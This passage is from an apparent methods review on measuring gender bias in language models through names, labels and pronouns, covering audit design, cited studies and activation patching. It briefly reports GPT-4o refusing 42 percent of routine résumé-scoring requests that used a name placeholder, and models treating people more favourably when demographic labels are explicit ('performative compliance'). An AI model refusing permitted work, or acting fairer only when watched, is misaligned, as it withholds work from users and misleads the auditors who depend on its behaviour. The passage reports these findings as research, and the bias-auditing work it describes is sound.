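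Only 56 percent of the Keishas in these records had Black mothers, so the name is a weaker racial signal than its frequent use in audits suggests. If DeShawn signals race more strongly, replacing Keisha with DeShawn slightly changes the racial signal as well as the gender, even though both names come from a list of Black names.

Researchers disagree about whether names signal social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from names. For *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) collected 151,899 judgments from 11,530 people, who on average assigned less education and income to Black and Hispanic names than to White ones. A gap in perceived class between Black and White names remained when respondents were told the person's education, though it was much smaller for graduates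 of Ivy League universities. Crabtree and colleagues cite Butler and Homola's *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* as evidence that such signals do not influence what people do. Both could be right, because people can associate a name with a class without acting on it.

Class, age and popularity bias a gender comparison only if they differ between the women's names and the men's names. If they are balanced across the two lists, they make the answers more variable but do not shift the average difference between the lists. For example, "Keisha" can suggest a certain class without biasing a gender audit, as long as "DeShawn" suggests the same one.

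*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case against using names as proxies for demographic groups. It cites a test on nearly 20,000 academic authors in which tools that guess gender or race from names had overall error rates between 4.6 and 86 percent. It also warns that such guesses routinely misgender transgender people and leave out non-binary people. These errors matter less in an audit with invented patients, which tests what a name suggests to the model. Gautam and colleagues accept that names sometimes measure how people are perceived better than how they identify.

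Another of their objections does apply to audits. Researchers usually drop names that are only weakly associated with gender, which changes the population they are studying. Many Chinese names lose their association with gender when written in the Latin alphabet. Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy but a girl's name in Germany. An audit that uses only strongly gendered American names doesn't show how a model treats people with names like these.

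### Which attributes affect a model's choices

Bhetwal and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a name's gender from that of the decade when it was popular. They gave small open models a sentence with a gap, such as "_ is going to a 20th high school reunion", and asked which of two first names fitted better. The names came from lists of the 500 most popular American names for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half of the pairs matched in gender but not decade, and the rest matched in decade but not gender. Each model gave 60,000 answers across 30 sentences.

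A regression then estimated how each attribute changed the log-odds of a name being chosen. A negative estimate means the attribute made the name less likely to be chosen.

| Model | Man's name | 1980s name | Popular name | White-associated name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | −0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
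| Gemma-2-9B | −0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

Gender has the largest coefficient in four of the five models. In Mistral-7B, the odds of choosing a name fall by a little over half if it is a man's. In Phi-3.5-mini, age and popularity both matter more than gender. By these coefficients, Phi would choose a woman's name over a man's name from the same decade, but a man's name from the 1980s over a woman's name from the 2010s. An experimenter who picked men's names that were older than the women's names would get the direction of the gender effect wrong.

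The multipliers in the study's text give a different impression, reaching 3.86 for age and 3.20 for popularity but only 2.20 for gender. They appear to be calculated from twice the coefficient for every attribute except gender, so the coefficients are a safer guide. The study is also inconsistent about which models it tested. Its methods section lists 1- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Gemma, but its results are for 8- and 9-billion-parameter versions.

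Choosing a name for a sentence is a very different task from assigning a triage level, and these models are small and date from 2024. The sentences may also partly explain the preference for older names, since several published examples describe adults with tax returns or retirement savings. The position of the name mattered more than any of its attributes. All five models favoured whichever name came first, by odds of between 2.5 and 22 to 1.

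### Whether the number of tokens matters

Bhetwal and colleagues found that the names chosen most often had about the same average number of tokens as the others, so they concluded that length was not relevant and left it out of the regression. This is weaker evidence than a coefficient near zero would have been, because an effect of length could be offset by an effect of popularity or race if either is correlated with length. The names were also all among the 500 most popular, so they probably don't vary much in length.

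Earlier models did respond to it. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested BERT, an early language model, on multiple-choice questions about social situations. They used 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and token count. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. When the person was called Nichelle, for example, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. They repeated this for hundreds of words to build a profile of each name.

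An and Rudinger could tell most groups of names apart almost perfectly by their profiles, whether the groups had the same race and gender but different token counts, or the same token count but a different race or gender. The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other early models that split names differently. For example, "Nancy" is one token in BERT and two in the others.

An and Rudinger's result and that of Bhetwal and colleagues can both be correct because they measured different things. The profiles show any consistent difference in how a model treats two groups of names, while comparing average token counts shows only a general preference for shorter or longer names. A model could associate different words with long names than with short ones without choosing long names any less often.

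An and Rudinger found that men's names are more likely than women's to be a single token. This is a concern for gender audits because replacing a woman's name with a man's may also shorten the name in tokens. Anyone can check this for an open model by running its tokenizer on the list of names.

### How strongly a name signals gender

Inside a model, a name's gender signal is a matter of degree, although the earlier formulas label every name as either a woman's ($F$) or a man's ($M$). An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, studied four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", averaged each word's activations over thousands of sentences, and found the direction in which the pairs differed most. They then measured how far 470 first names lay along this direction.

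A name's position correlated strongly with the share of women among Americans who have that name, and with the model's answer when asked whether the name was male or female. A simple classifier using only that position could predict the more common gender for 68 to 81 percent of the names, depending on the model. The list included ambiguous names by design.

A name's gender signal also depends on context. When An and colleagues added an occupation, names moved toward the female end if most workers in that job were women, as in nursing, and toward the male end if most were men. Ambiguous names moved most. Strongly gendered names mostly kept their gender, except in the model OLMo-7B.

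These differences affected the models' answers. An and colleagues removed the names and gendered pronouns from biographies, inserted each of the 470 names, and asked for the person's occupation. Llama-3.1-8B recognised dietitians more often when they had women's names and pastors more often when they had men's. It called one dietitian a personal trainer when the name was Dakota (30 percent female) but a dietitian when it was Ivory (59 percent female). Across occupations, the measured bias correlated moderately with how strongly a name's internal gender signal was linked to the model's predictions (0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral-7B). But the internal signal did not reflect the bias for some occupations, including nurses and journalists.

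The size of a name effect depends on which names represent each gender. A swap from Keisha to DeShawn covers most of the range of gender association, while a swap between two mildly gendered names covers much less and should usually have a smaller effect. Two audits of the same model could report different name effects simply because they used different names.

### When the label contradicts the name

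The 2×2 design requires pairing some names with mismatched gender labels, and these pairs are the hardest case for information equivalence. "Keisha, 59-year-old male" differs from "Keisha, 59-year-old female" by one word, but it also contains an apparent contradiction. A model might treat the label as a typing error, infer that the patient is transgender, or accept that the patient is a man with an unusual name.

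Suppose the label and the name have constant effects $l$ and $n$, and that the contradiction adds $d_F$ to the outcome for "Keisha, male" and $d_M$ for "DeShawn, female". Then

$$L_F = l - d_F, \qquad L_M = l + d_M, \qquad I = -(d_F + d_M)$$

Changing only the label in Keisha's record to "male" makes it contradict her name, so $L_F$ measures the effect of the label minus the effect of that contradiction. If the model ignores "male" as an error and still responds as if Keisha were a woman, the two effects cancel and $L_F$ is zero, however much gender otherwise affects the model's output.

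When both contradictions have the same effect, they show up only in the interaction, as in the earlier invented model that penalises mismatches. When they differ, the averages become

$$L = l + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_M - d_F), \qquad N = n - \tfrac{1}{2}(d_M - d_F)$$

Part of the credit then moves between label and name, although the sum is still right.

In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) directly tested how models interpret such conflicts. They gave five models sentences containing a name and a pronoun, and asked whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary, based on the pronouns. The table shows how often the answer matched the pronoun, with 600 sentences for each combination.

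| Model | "He", man's name (%) | "He", woman's name (%) | "She", woman's name (%) | "She", man's name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.5 | 41.7 | 95.5 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 96.5 | 75.7 | 90.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 81.9 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always followed the pronoun. Claude 4 Sonnet usually did so for a man's name with "she" but not for a woman's name with "he", so for this model $d_F$ and $d_M$ could be quite different. The table does not separate the wrong answers by type, so a wrong answer could mean that the model followed the name or that it took the mismatch as a sign of a non-binary person.

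The problem is hard to see in Claude's overall score of 95.6 percent on mismatched sentences, because only 600 of the 13,200 sentences combined "he" with a woman's name. Most of the others used newer pronouns such as "xe", which Claude handled well.

Other tests also found models overriding the stated gender. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that Claude 4 often "corrects" a pronoun to fit the gender it infers. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, told open models that Elizabeth's pronouns were "he/him/his", and some generated text insisting that Elizabeth was a girl. In *ProText* (2026), a benchmark of longer texts, misgendering was below 5 percent when the text contained gendered pronouns and common when it did not. Models usually follow explicit gender cues, but how reliably they do so depends on the model and the direction of the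 mismatch.

These results are mildly reassuring about DeepSeek-V3.1 in the triage experiment, because its predecessor followed the pronoun in nearly every case where the name and pronoun didn't match. But Tang and colleagues told the models to go by the pronouns, and a triage prompt doesn't include that instruction. A model could also accept that Keisha is male and still give the record less weight because it seems to contain an error.

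Survey researchers face a similar limit when they cross many attributes. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials, which no reader would find plausible. Survey researchers can drop such combinations, but dropping "Keisha, male" and "DeShawn, female" would make it impossible to measure the interaction between name and gender label. It is better to keep them and ask the model, in a separate request, what gender the patient is and whether the record contains an error. This follows Dafoe and colleagues' advice to measure what readers infer. The check is only partial, because a model may interpret the record differently during triage than when asked about it directly.

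### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to separate gender from the other information in a name is to use many names for each gender, so that the quirks of individual names average out. *Name of Thrones* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2025) used 50 first names for each combination of gender and five ethnic groups, and paired them with last names to make 45,000 full names. GPT-4o-mini predicted higher school mathematics scores for girls than for boys in every group, but the difference ranged from 0.6 points for Thai names to 2.0 for White names. A girl's name raised the model's estimate of a student's chance of becoming a chief executive by 1.1 points for White students but lowered it by 0.4 for Indian students. Averaging over all the names would have hidden this reversal. Using more names also won't remove systematic differences between women's and men's names, such as differences in token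 count.

The analysis also has to take account of how many names there are. Treating names as random effects means regarding them as a sample from a larger population and allowing each to have its own effect on the outcome. If these effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each gender has $k$ names, the choice of names alone gives the estimated name effect a margin of error of about

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$$

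Suppose the probability of an urgent rating varies between names of the same gender with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With five names per gender, the margin of error from this variation is about 2.5 points, and adding more patients does not reduce it. With 50 names per gender, it falls to 0.8 points. An analysis that ignores this variation will make a result from five names look far more precise than it is.

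The method assumes that the names resemble a random sample, which they seldom do. Of the 89 name-based audits of race that Gaddis reviewed, 37.5 percent reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a popular list published in 2005. When the names don't resemble a random sample, the results apply to the names tested and perhaps to similar ones, but not to women's and men's names in general.

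Matching addresses the systematic differences directly by pairing each woman's name with a man's name of similar popularity, decade, racial association, parental education and token count. But every added criterion shrinks the list, and the remaining names may be unusual. Stating an attribute in the prompt is easier but less reliable, since class perceptions persisted in Crabtree and colleagues' study. The stated attribute can also conflict with the name. The triage record gives the patient's age, which should override the age suggested by the name, but Aaliyah was rare in the United States before the 1990s and is an odd name for a 59-year-old.

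Gender-neutral names avoid the contradiction between label and name, since neither "Taylor, female" nor "Taylor, male" looks like a mistake. In Tang and colleagues' test, Claude 4 Sonnet followed "he" in 99.8 percent of sentences with a neutral name, compared with 41.7 percent with a woman's name. Neutral names worked less well with Qwen-Turbo, which followed "she" only 78.5 percent of the time. In An and colleagues' experiments, the perceived gender of ambiguous names also shifted most with context, so a patient's occupation or medical history may have more influence when the name is neutral. An experiment with only neutral names can measure the effect of the label, but not the effect of a gendered name or the interaction between the two.

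## Whether labels, pronouns and names lead to the same conclusion

Most audits use a single gender cue. One team writes "female patient", another writes "she", and a third calls the patient Keisha. Readers then compare the results as if all three had tested the same thing. This comparison is valid only if each cue changes the model's answers in the same way and produces the same gap between women and men.

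For prompt $i$, let $Y_i(0)$ be the mean answer with no gender cue and $Y_i(k,g)$ the mean answer when cue $k$ indicates gender $g$. The shift that the cue causes, and the gap between women and men under that cue, are

$$S_i(k,g) = Y_i(k,g) - Y_i(0), \qquad G_i(k) = Y_i(k,f) - Y_i(k,m)$$

Two fully interchangeable cues give the same shift on every prompt. A weaker requirement is that they give the same gap on average. An invented triage model shows how two cues can meet the weaker requirement without being fully interchangeable. The numbers are gaps in the probability of an urgent rating, and each of the two complaints accounts for half of the patients.

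| Cue | Chest pain | Abdominal pain | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | −0.08 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Pronoun | −0.04 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Name | 0 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

The label and the name produce the same average gap, but they affect entirely different patients. The label and the pronoun affect the same patients, so their gaps are perfectly correlated across prompts, but an audit based on pronouns would find half as much bias as one based on labels. Correlations and comparisons of averages therefore can't replace each other.

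Noise also limits how closely the measured gaps for two cues can correlate. If the true gaps for cues $k$ and $l$ correlate at $r$, and repeat runs of each cue correlate at $\rho_k$ and $\rho_l$ respectively, the measured gaps will correlate at only about $r\sqrt{\rho_k\rho_l}$. When repeat runs of each cue correlate at 0.6, even perfectly interchangeable cues will correlate at only about 0.6, and someone without the repeat runs would wrongly conclude that the cues differ.

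### The largest comparison of cues

Tonneau and colleagues started from 501 questions that a user might ask a chatbot about their own health, salary or legal position, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. They varied the wording, jobs and cities to make 14,440 questions whose answers should not depend on gender or race. The study varies the gender of the user, rather than that of a patient or applicant whom the model judges.

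They then signalled the user's identity in four ways. The first two were notes in the chatbot's memory, which gave either a first name from one of three lists of 200 names each or an explicit description such as "User is a Black male". The third was an earlier conversation by a real user of known race and gender, taken from one of two datasets. The fourth, African American dialect, signalled only race. The combinations produced 14.8 million prompts, which the researchers ran on GPT-5.2, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

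Tonneau and colleagues calculated the shift each cue caused on every question, then correlated the shifts between cues. Their detailed figures are for race, but they report similar patterns for gender. The shifts correlated at about 0.99 between different name lists, 0.92 between the two conversation datasets, 0.84 between names and explicit descriptions, and only about 0.7 between conversations and the other cues. The correlation was 0.98 between Black and White users signalled by the same cue, but 0.66 when different cues signalled the same group. They conclude that the way a prompt signals identity affects the answers more than the identity itself does.

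The highest of these correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because every shift is measured from the same no-cue answer. The data contain only one such answer per question for GPT-5.2 and three for the open models. Suppose GPT-5.2 would answer "yes" to a borderline question half the time, regardless of the name. If its single no-cue answer is "no", every name list shows a shift of +0.5 on that question, and if it is "yes", every list shows −0.5. Across many such questions, the shifts for different name lists would correlate almost perfectly even though the names had no effect. This shared noise also raises the correlation between Black and White users.

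The lower correlations for conversations are harder to attribute to noise, because each dataset supplies 200 conversations, enough to average out most of it. But adding a conversation lengthens the average prompt from 42 words to 182 or 288, and most of the added text is polite and positive. Much of the shift may come from this extra text, regardless of who wrote it.

The gap between women and men does not depend on the no-cue baseline, which cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Tonneau and colleagues report this gap as a ratio, where a value above 1 means that women get more "yes" answers or higher salary recommendations than men. The table shows the lowest and highest ratio that any cue produced, and how many cues differed from the majority on whether the model favoured women, favoured men or treated them equally.

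| Advice | Model | Female/male ratio, lowest to highest | Cues that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GPT-5.2 | 0.985–1.001 | 1 of 7 |
| Health | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.977–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Health | OLMo-2-7B | 0.994–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.989–1.019 | 1 of 6 |
| Legal | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.990–1.032 | 2 of 7 |
| Legal | OLMo-2-7B | 1.003–1.046 | 0 of 7 |
| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
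| Salary | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.976–1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Salary | OLMo-2-7B | 0.976–1.004 | 2 of 7 |

In eight of the nine rows, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. Someone who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority 22.6 percent of the time for gender, compared with 32.4 percent for race.

These reversals are real by the study's own test, but many are tiny. With one cue, GPT-5.2 recommends salaries 0.1 percent lower for women than for men, and with another, 0.7 percent higher. On a salary of $90,000, that is $90 less or $630 more. In a smaller repeat test, GPT-5.2's average salary recommendation ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on which cue, if any, the prompt contained. The choice of cue clearly affects the recommended salary, and much more than the user's gender does.

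Results from name lists never disagreed with the majority about gender, so all 14 disagreements came from explicit descriptions and conversations. This is partly because three of the seven or so cues are name lists, which give very similar results and so make up much of the majority. Tonneau and colleagues got the same disagreement rate when they replaced the majority with a precision-weighted average, but that average also depends heavily on names, since the three lists supplied nearly 60 percent of the prompts.

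Another weakness of the conversations is that each dataset puts the same 100 by women and 100 by men before every question. If the women happened to discuss different topics from the men, any resulting difference in the answers would look like a gender effect. Adding more questions would not remove it, just as adding patients does not make up for a short list of names.

Tonneau and colleagues offer two reasons why different cues give different results. One is the other material that comes with a cue, such as the length and tone of a conversation. The other is the strength of the signal, which they measured for race by asking the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified a Black user in 99.3 percent of prompts with an explicit description, in 9 to 36 percent of those with a name, and in well under 1 percent of those with a conversation. Where the guessed race had a significant effect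 on the answers, that effect was larger than the effect of the race the cue was meant to signal. Names probably signal gender much more reliably than race, so the label and the name should be closer in strength in a gender audit. The researchers caution that all their gender comparisons involve users presented as Black or White, so the results may partly reflect race.

A concurrent study by Weeber and colleagues (2026), *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested more models, tasks and attributes and also found that the choice of cue changes conclusions about personalization.

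### The same direction in hiring, loans and admissions

A second large study, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), found no reversals for gender. A language model read a few sample applications, proposed attributes that might affect a decision, and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one attribute. Seven models then decided on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The statistical test compared the number of flips in each direction, so it corresponds to the net directional count.

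In the hiring task, the automated procedure generated six ways of varying gender. Five of the seven models showed a significant effect of 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points with at least one of them. Across the three tasks, all 22 significant gender effects favoured women. When the researchers repeated the loan test on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, they found a gender effect every time.

However, the six variations overlap in the cues they change. Some change the pronouns after the applicant's name, some change the first name (Neil becomes Neila), and some put a word such as "male" before a job title. One changes both name and pronouns, turning "Allison Kelly (She/her)" into "Allen Kelly (He/him)". The results table lists the variations under headings such as "gender" and "gender identity", which do not show which cue changed. Adding "male" to a job title is closer to a removal test than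 to a swap if the other version leaves the word out.

The evidence for this consistency is also incomplete. Of the 42 combinations of six variations and seven models, only 11 produced a reported effect, four of them in Claude Sonnet 4 and three in GPT-4.1. In another 20, either the effect was not significant or the procedure never proposed that variation for that model. Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for biases that models do not mention, so they excluded the remaining 11, in which the model cited gender as a reason in more than 30 percent of the relevant responses. Their tables do not show the direction of the excluded effects.

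Even so, 22 effects in the same direction would be very unlikely if the direction depended on the cue. The two studies can both be right, mainly because they measured gaps of different sizes. If a model favours women by 4 points and the choice of cue moves this by 1 point either way, it will favour women with every cue. If it favours women by 0.3 points, the same variation will make it favour women with some cues and men with others. Arcuschin and colleagues report effects of 1.5 to 6 points, while most of the ratios in the advice study are within 2 percent of equality.

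The two studies also use different cues. Many of Arcuschin and colleagues' gender variations use names, the cue that always agreed with the majority in the advice study, and none resembles a conversation history. Arcuschin and colleagues corrected strictly for multiple testing, so a weak effect in favour of men would not have appeared in their tables, whereas Tonneau and colleagues counted very small differences as reversals. The studies had no models in common, and a model may treat women differently when it judges applicants than when it advises users.

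In the two studies, names, pronouns and labels usually produce gender gaps in the same direction when the gap is more than a few percentage points, which supports treating them as interchangeable to a limited extent. Neither study shows that the cues affect the same individual applicants or questions. Testing this directly would require correlating $G_i(k)$ between cues, with enough repeat runs to correct for noise.

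### Pronouns with and without a gendered name

Two studies varied names and pronouns separately. One experiment in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* used 25 common women's names and 25 common men's names. The other used 25 gender-neutral names, such as Jordan and Casey, followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". Each name appeared on 120 résumés, and the models answered separate questions about whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was, and what to pay. The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are useful for comparing the effects of names and pronouns but not as evidence about current systems.

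The two sets of names mostly led to the same conclusions. Women were more likely to get the job and received higher ratings for qualifications, but most models offered them less pay. The qualification gap was larger with pronouns, and for Llama 2 7B and Mistral the pay gap was about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. An explicit pronoun may be a stronger signal of gender than a name. But the experiments also used different first names, so part of the difference could come from the names Jordan and Casey.

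The cues appear to disagree more when compared only by statistical significance, but a difference in significance does not establish that they had different effects. On the basic hiring question, Gemini's answers differed significantly by gender with pronouns ($p = 0.006$) but not with gendered names ($p = 0.48$). GPT-3.5 showed the reverse, with $p = 0.26$ for pronouns and $p = 0.01$ for names. One gap can be just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it, so showing that the cues had different effects would require a test of the difference between the two gaps.

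An employer may also infer from pronouns in brackets that the applicant chose to disclose them. Arcuschin and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure separately for one model, which accepted 27.5 percent of candidates with listed pronouns and 29.1 percent of those without, a difference that was not significant. In a comparison of "she/her" with "he/him", both candidates disclose their pronouns, so any effect of disclosure cancels out unless the model treats it differently for women and men.

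The second study found no gender effect with either kind of change, but its main test could have missed one. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to rate, from 1 to 7, how likeable and approachable a person seemed from a short profile. They wrote six profiles and changed the name and pronouns in each, so that Dominic became Dominique and "he" became "she". The original profiles averaged 4.22 and the changed ones 4.21.

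The original set contained three men and three women, and the changed set reversed their genders. Suppose every model gives 0.3 points more to anyone presented as a woman. Three of the six profiles in each set gain 0.3 points, which raises both averages by 0.15. The difference between the sets is therefore zero, however strong the preference. Comparing all the female versions with all the male versions would reveal the preference, and the existing ratings are enough to do this. Mahmud and colleagues also had 198 people rate the profiles and compared the original and changed versions in the same way, so the absence of a gender effect in the human ratings has the same problem.

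The pronoun test found no clear difference between "she" and "he". It used one profile, of a person called Alex Wilson, with three sets of pronouns. The average rating was 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they". Calculated from the published statistics, the margin of error on the difference between "she" and "he" is about 0.13 points, so the result is compatible with anything from no effect to a disadvantage of about 0.24 points for women. This is small compared with the gap of about two points between attractive and mixed profiles. However, a single profile is limited evidence of how pronouns work in general. The two tests can't show what a name adds to a pronoun, because the first test cannot measure an overall preference and the pronoun test covers only Alex.

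### When the name is the only cue

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* reports that names are the main channel for gender bias. In the study, five models scored 60 American résumés, rewritten in the standard Japanese format, with each résumé appearing under 12 men's names and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. A privacy filter then replaced the names with a placeholder. In the four models that could be compared, this reduced the advantage for women by 0.135 points, from 0.139 to almost zero.

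This result was almost inevitable, because the man's and the woman's versions differed only in the name. Redacting it made the prompts identical, like the blinded twins in the triage audit. The result confirms that the résumés contained no other difference, but it can't show whether a model would rely on the name if the résumé also stated the candidate's gender. To test that, the study would have needed a gender field that remained after the name was removed.

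The redacted prompts give a better measure of noise because the two prompts in each pair are identical. Even at temperature 0, the models gave them different scores in 17 percent of pairs. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, about four times the average effect of the names.

The comparison excludes GPT-4o because it refused 42 percent of the requests that contained the placeholder. GPT-4o had shown the strongest preference for women relative to the spread of its scores, which probably explains why the effect is 0.139 without it and 0.162 with it. The refusals also show that a placeholder is not always neutral, because replacing the name changed whether GPT-4o answered, an effect unrelated to the candidate's gender.

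### Stated gender and gender that the model must work out

Explicit labels may make a model more careful to avoid bias, as Young and Matthews suspected in their pain study. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested this idea with 100 everyday moral dilemmas. Each has two options, one of which is better for the person at the centre of the story. The model first chooses without any information about that person's identity. It then receives the gender and race of four people, A to D, and chooses an option for each of them as the person in the story.

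In the direct version, the prompt lists everyone's gender and race. In the puzzled version, the model has to deduce the same facts from clues such as "A is not a woman" and "C and D have the same gender". With puzzles, the researchers can check whether the model found the answer. The 13 models in the main analysis correctly identified between 91 and 100 percent of the people in the hardest puzzles, and restricting the analysis to correct solutions didn't change the result.

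Hiding the labels made the models' decisions less favourable. Of the decisions that originally favoured the person, the share that became unfavourable was 4.4 percentage points higher in the puzzled version than in the direct one. The share of decisions that changed in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. Shafiei and colleagues call this "performative compliance" and argue that explicit labels make models look fairer than they are.

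The difference between women's and men's net results is more relevant for comparing the two groups. A net result is the rate of changes in a person's favour minus the rate of changes against them. With stated labels, the average net result was +2.8 points for women and +0.5 for men, a gap of 2.3. With puzzles, it was −0.9 for women and −2.7 for men, a gap of 1.8. Results were less favourable to both groups with puzzles, but the average advantage for women hardly changed.

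Individual models varied much more. Positive numbers in the table mean that the model treated women more favourably than men.

| Model | Gap with stated labels (points) | Gap with puzzles (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.4 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +4.9 | +5.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | −6.0 | +9.7 |
| Ministral 8B | +3.2 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +7.4 | −6.6 |
| Average of 13 models | +2.3 | +1.8 |

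The gap changed direction between stated and hidden labels in five of the 13 models, which would reverse the conclusion about those models, but most of these reversals could be chance. The published error estimates imply margins of error of roughly 8 to 15 points on each of these gaps, if the errors for women and men are independent. The most convincing reversal is OLMo's change of 14 points, which is only about twice its standard error.

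Solving a logic puzzle also takes effort, which might affect decisions regardless of gender. Shafiei and colleagues argue that a general disturbance would have raised both rates, not mainly the harmful one. Their control experiment only partly supports this. They gave the models the same kind of puzzle without demographic content and identified the people by name. For the leading models, the visibility of the label explained the shift, but for the smaller ones, the effort of reasoning explained most of it.

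A simpler version of the test removed the puzzle and used first names typical of a culture to signal identity. Most models shifted in the same direction as with the puzzles. Of these experiments, this one is closest to an ordinary choice between a label and a name. The result suggests that an audit based on labels can underestimate how often a model decides against the people it is told about, even when the audit gets the average gap between women and men about right.

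## How gender cues combine inside the model

The experiments so far changed only the prompt, so they don't show whether the model combines "female" and "Keisha" into one internal signal of gender or whether each affects the output separately. Experiments on a model's activations could settle this, but none of the studies below has traced how a label and a name affect the same decision. The closest evidence comes from studies of other pairs of cues, gender stereotypes and hiring, all of which used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

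### Patching and removing activations

At each layer, the activations for the last token of the prompt matter most here, because the model uses them to choose the first word of its answer.

Activation patching is the name for copying activations from one run into another, as in the earlier example of "male" and "female". With the triage prompts, it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "DeShawn, 59-year-old male" and save the last token's activations at, say, layer 15.
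2. Run it on "Keisha, 59-year-old female" and note the probability of an urgent rating.
3. Run Keisha's prompt again, but overwrite the activations at layer 15 with DeShawn's and let the later layers continue from there.

If Keisha's probability rises from 0.52 to DeShawn's 0.60, the activations at that location carry the difference between the two patients. If it stays at 0.52, either those activations don't carry the difference or the later layers compensate for the change.

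Patching is the internal version of a swap. For the internal version of a removal, researchers first look for a direction that represents gender. They average the activations over many prompts about women and many about men, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction $v$ and the current activations $h$. The edit is

$$h' = (I - \alpha vv^{\top})h = h - \alpha(v^{\top}h)\,v$$

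where $I$ is the identity matrix, not the interaction. The number $v^{\top}h$ measures how far the activations lie along the gender direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Take activations with only two numbers, $h=(3,4)$, and let the gender direction be $v=(1,0)$. With $\alpha=1$ the result is $(0,4)$, so the gender component is gone and the rest is untouched. With $\alpha=5$ the result is $(-12,4)$. That is no longer a removal, because the gender component now points the other way and is four times as large.

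*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of experiment to the study of gender bias. It applied causal mediation analysis, an existing method that divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. The mediators were individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and individual neurons. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, the experiment used an operation called "set-gender" to replace a word in the prompt. The natural indirect effect of a head is the change in bias when the prompt stays the same but the head takes the value it would have had after the replacement. The study found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network, and that some components amplified the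 bias while others reduced it.

### Two implicit cues in one conversation

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how demographic cues combine in a model's activations and answers, but they did not test a label against a name. The conversations in their main tests contain only indirect cues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games. Each pair of cues also concerns two different attributes, such as race and gender, whereas "female" and "Keisha" both signal gender.

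GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched conversations. Conversations within a set cover the same topics and differ only in their cues, and all of them end with a request for five films. To combine race and gender, the researchers used the adding-cues design described earlier, with two user turns containing a racial cue and two containing a gender cue. The comparison conversations keep one kind of cue and replace the other with neutral remarks, so each kind appears in two turns whether it is alone or combined. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4.

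Yan and colleagues patched activations from conversations with hints into neutral ones, one layer at a time. They ranked the layers by how closely the patched model's next-word probabilities matched those of the conversation with hints, and kept the top ten. A high score in the last few layers is only weak evidence of a special mechanism, because by then nearly everything that affects the next word has reached the position where the model predicts it. In the top ten layers, larger changes in activations from a cue often came with larger changes in the recommended films. The correlation reached 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama, but was much weaker where the recommendations barely changed.

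For the pairs, let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the changes in activation that the two cues cause separately, and $v_{AB}$ the change they cause together, all measured from the same neutral conversation. Yan and colleagues looked for the weights that best satisfy

$$v_{AB} \approx w_A v_A + w_B v_B$$

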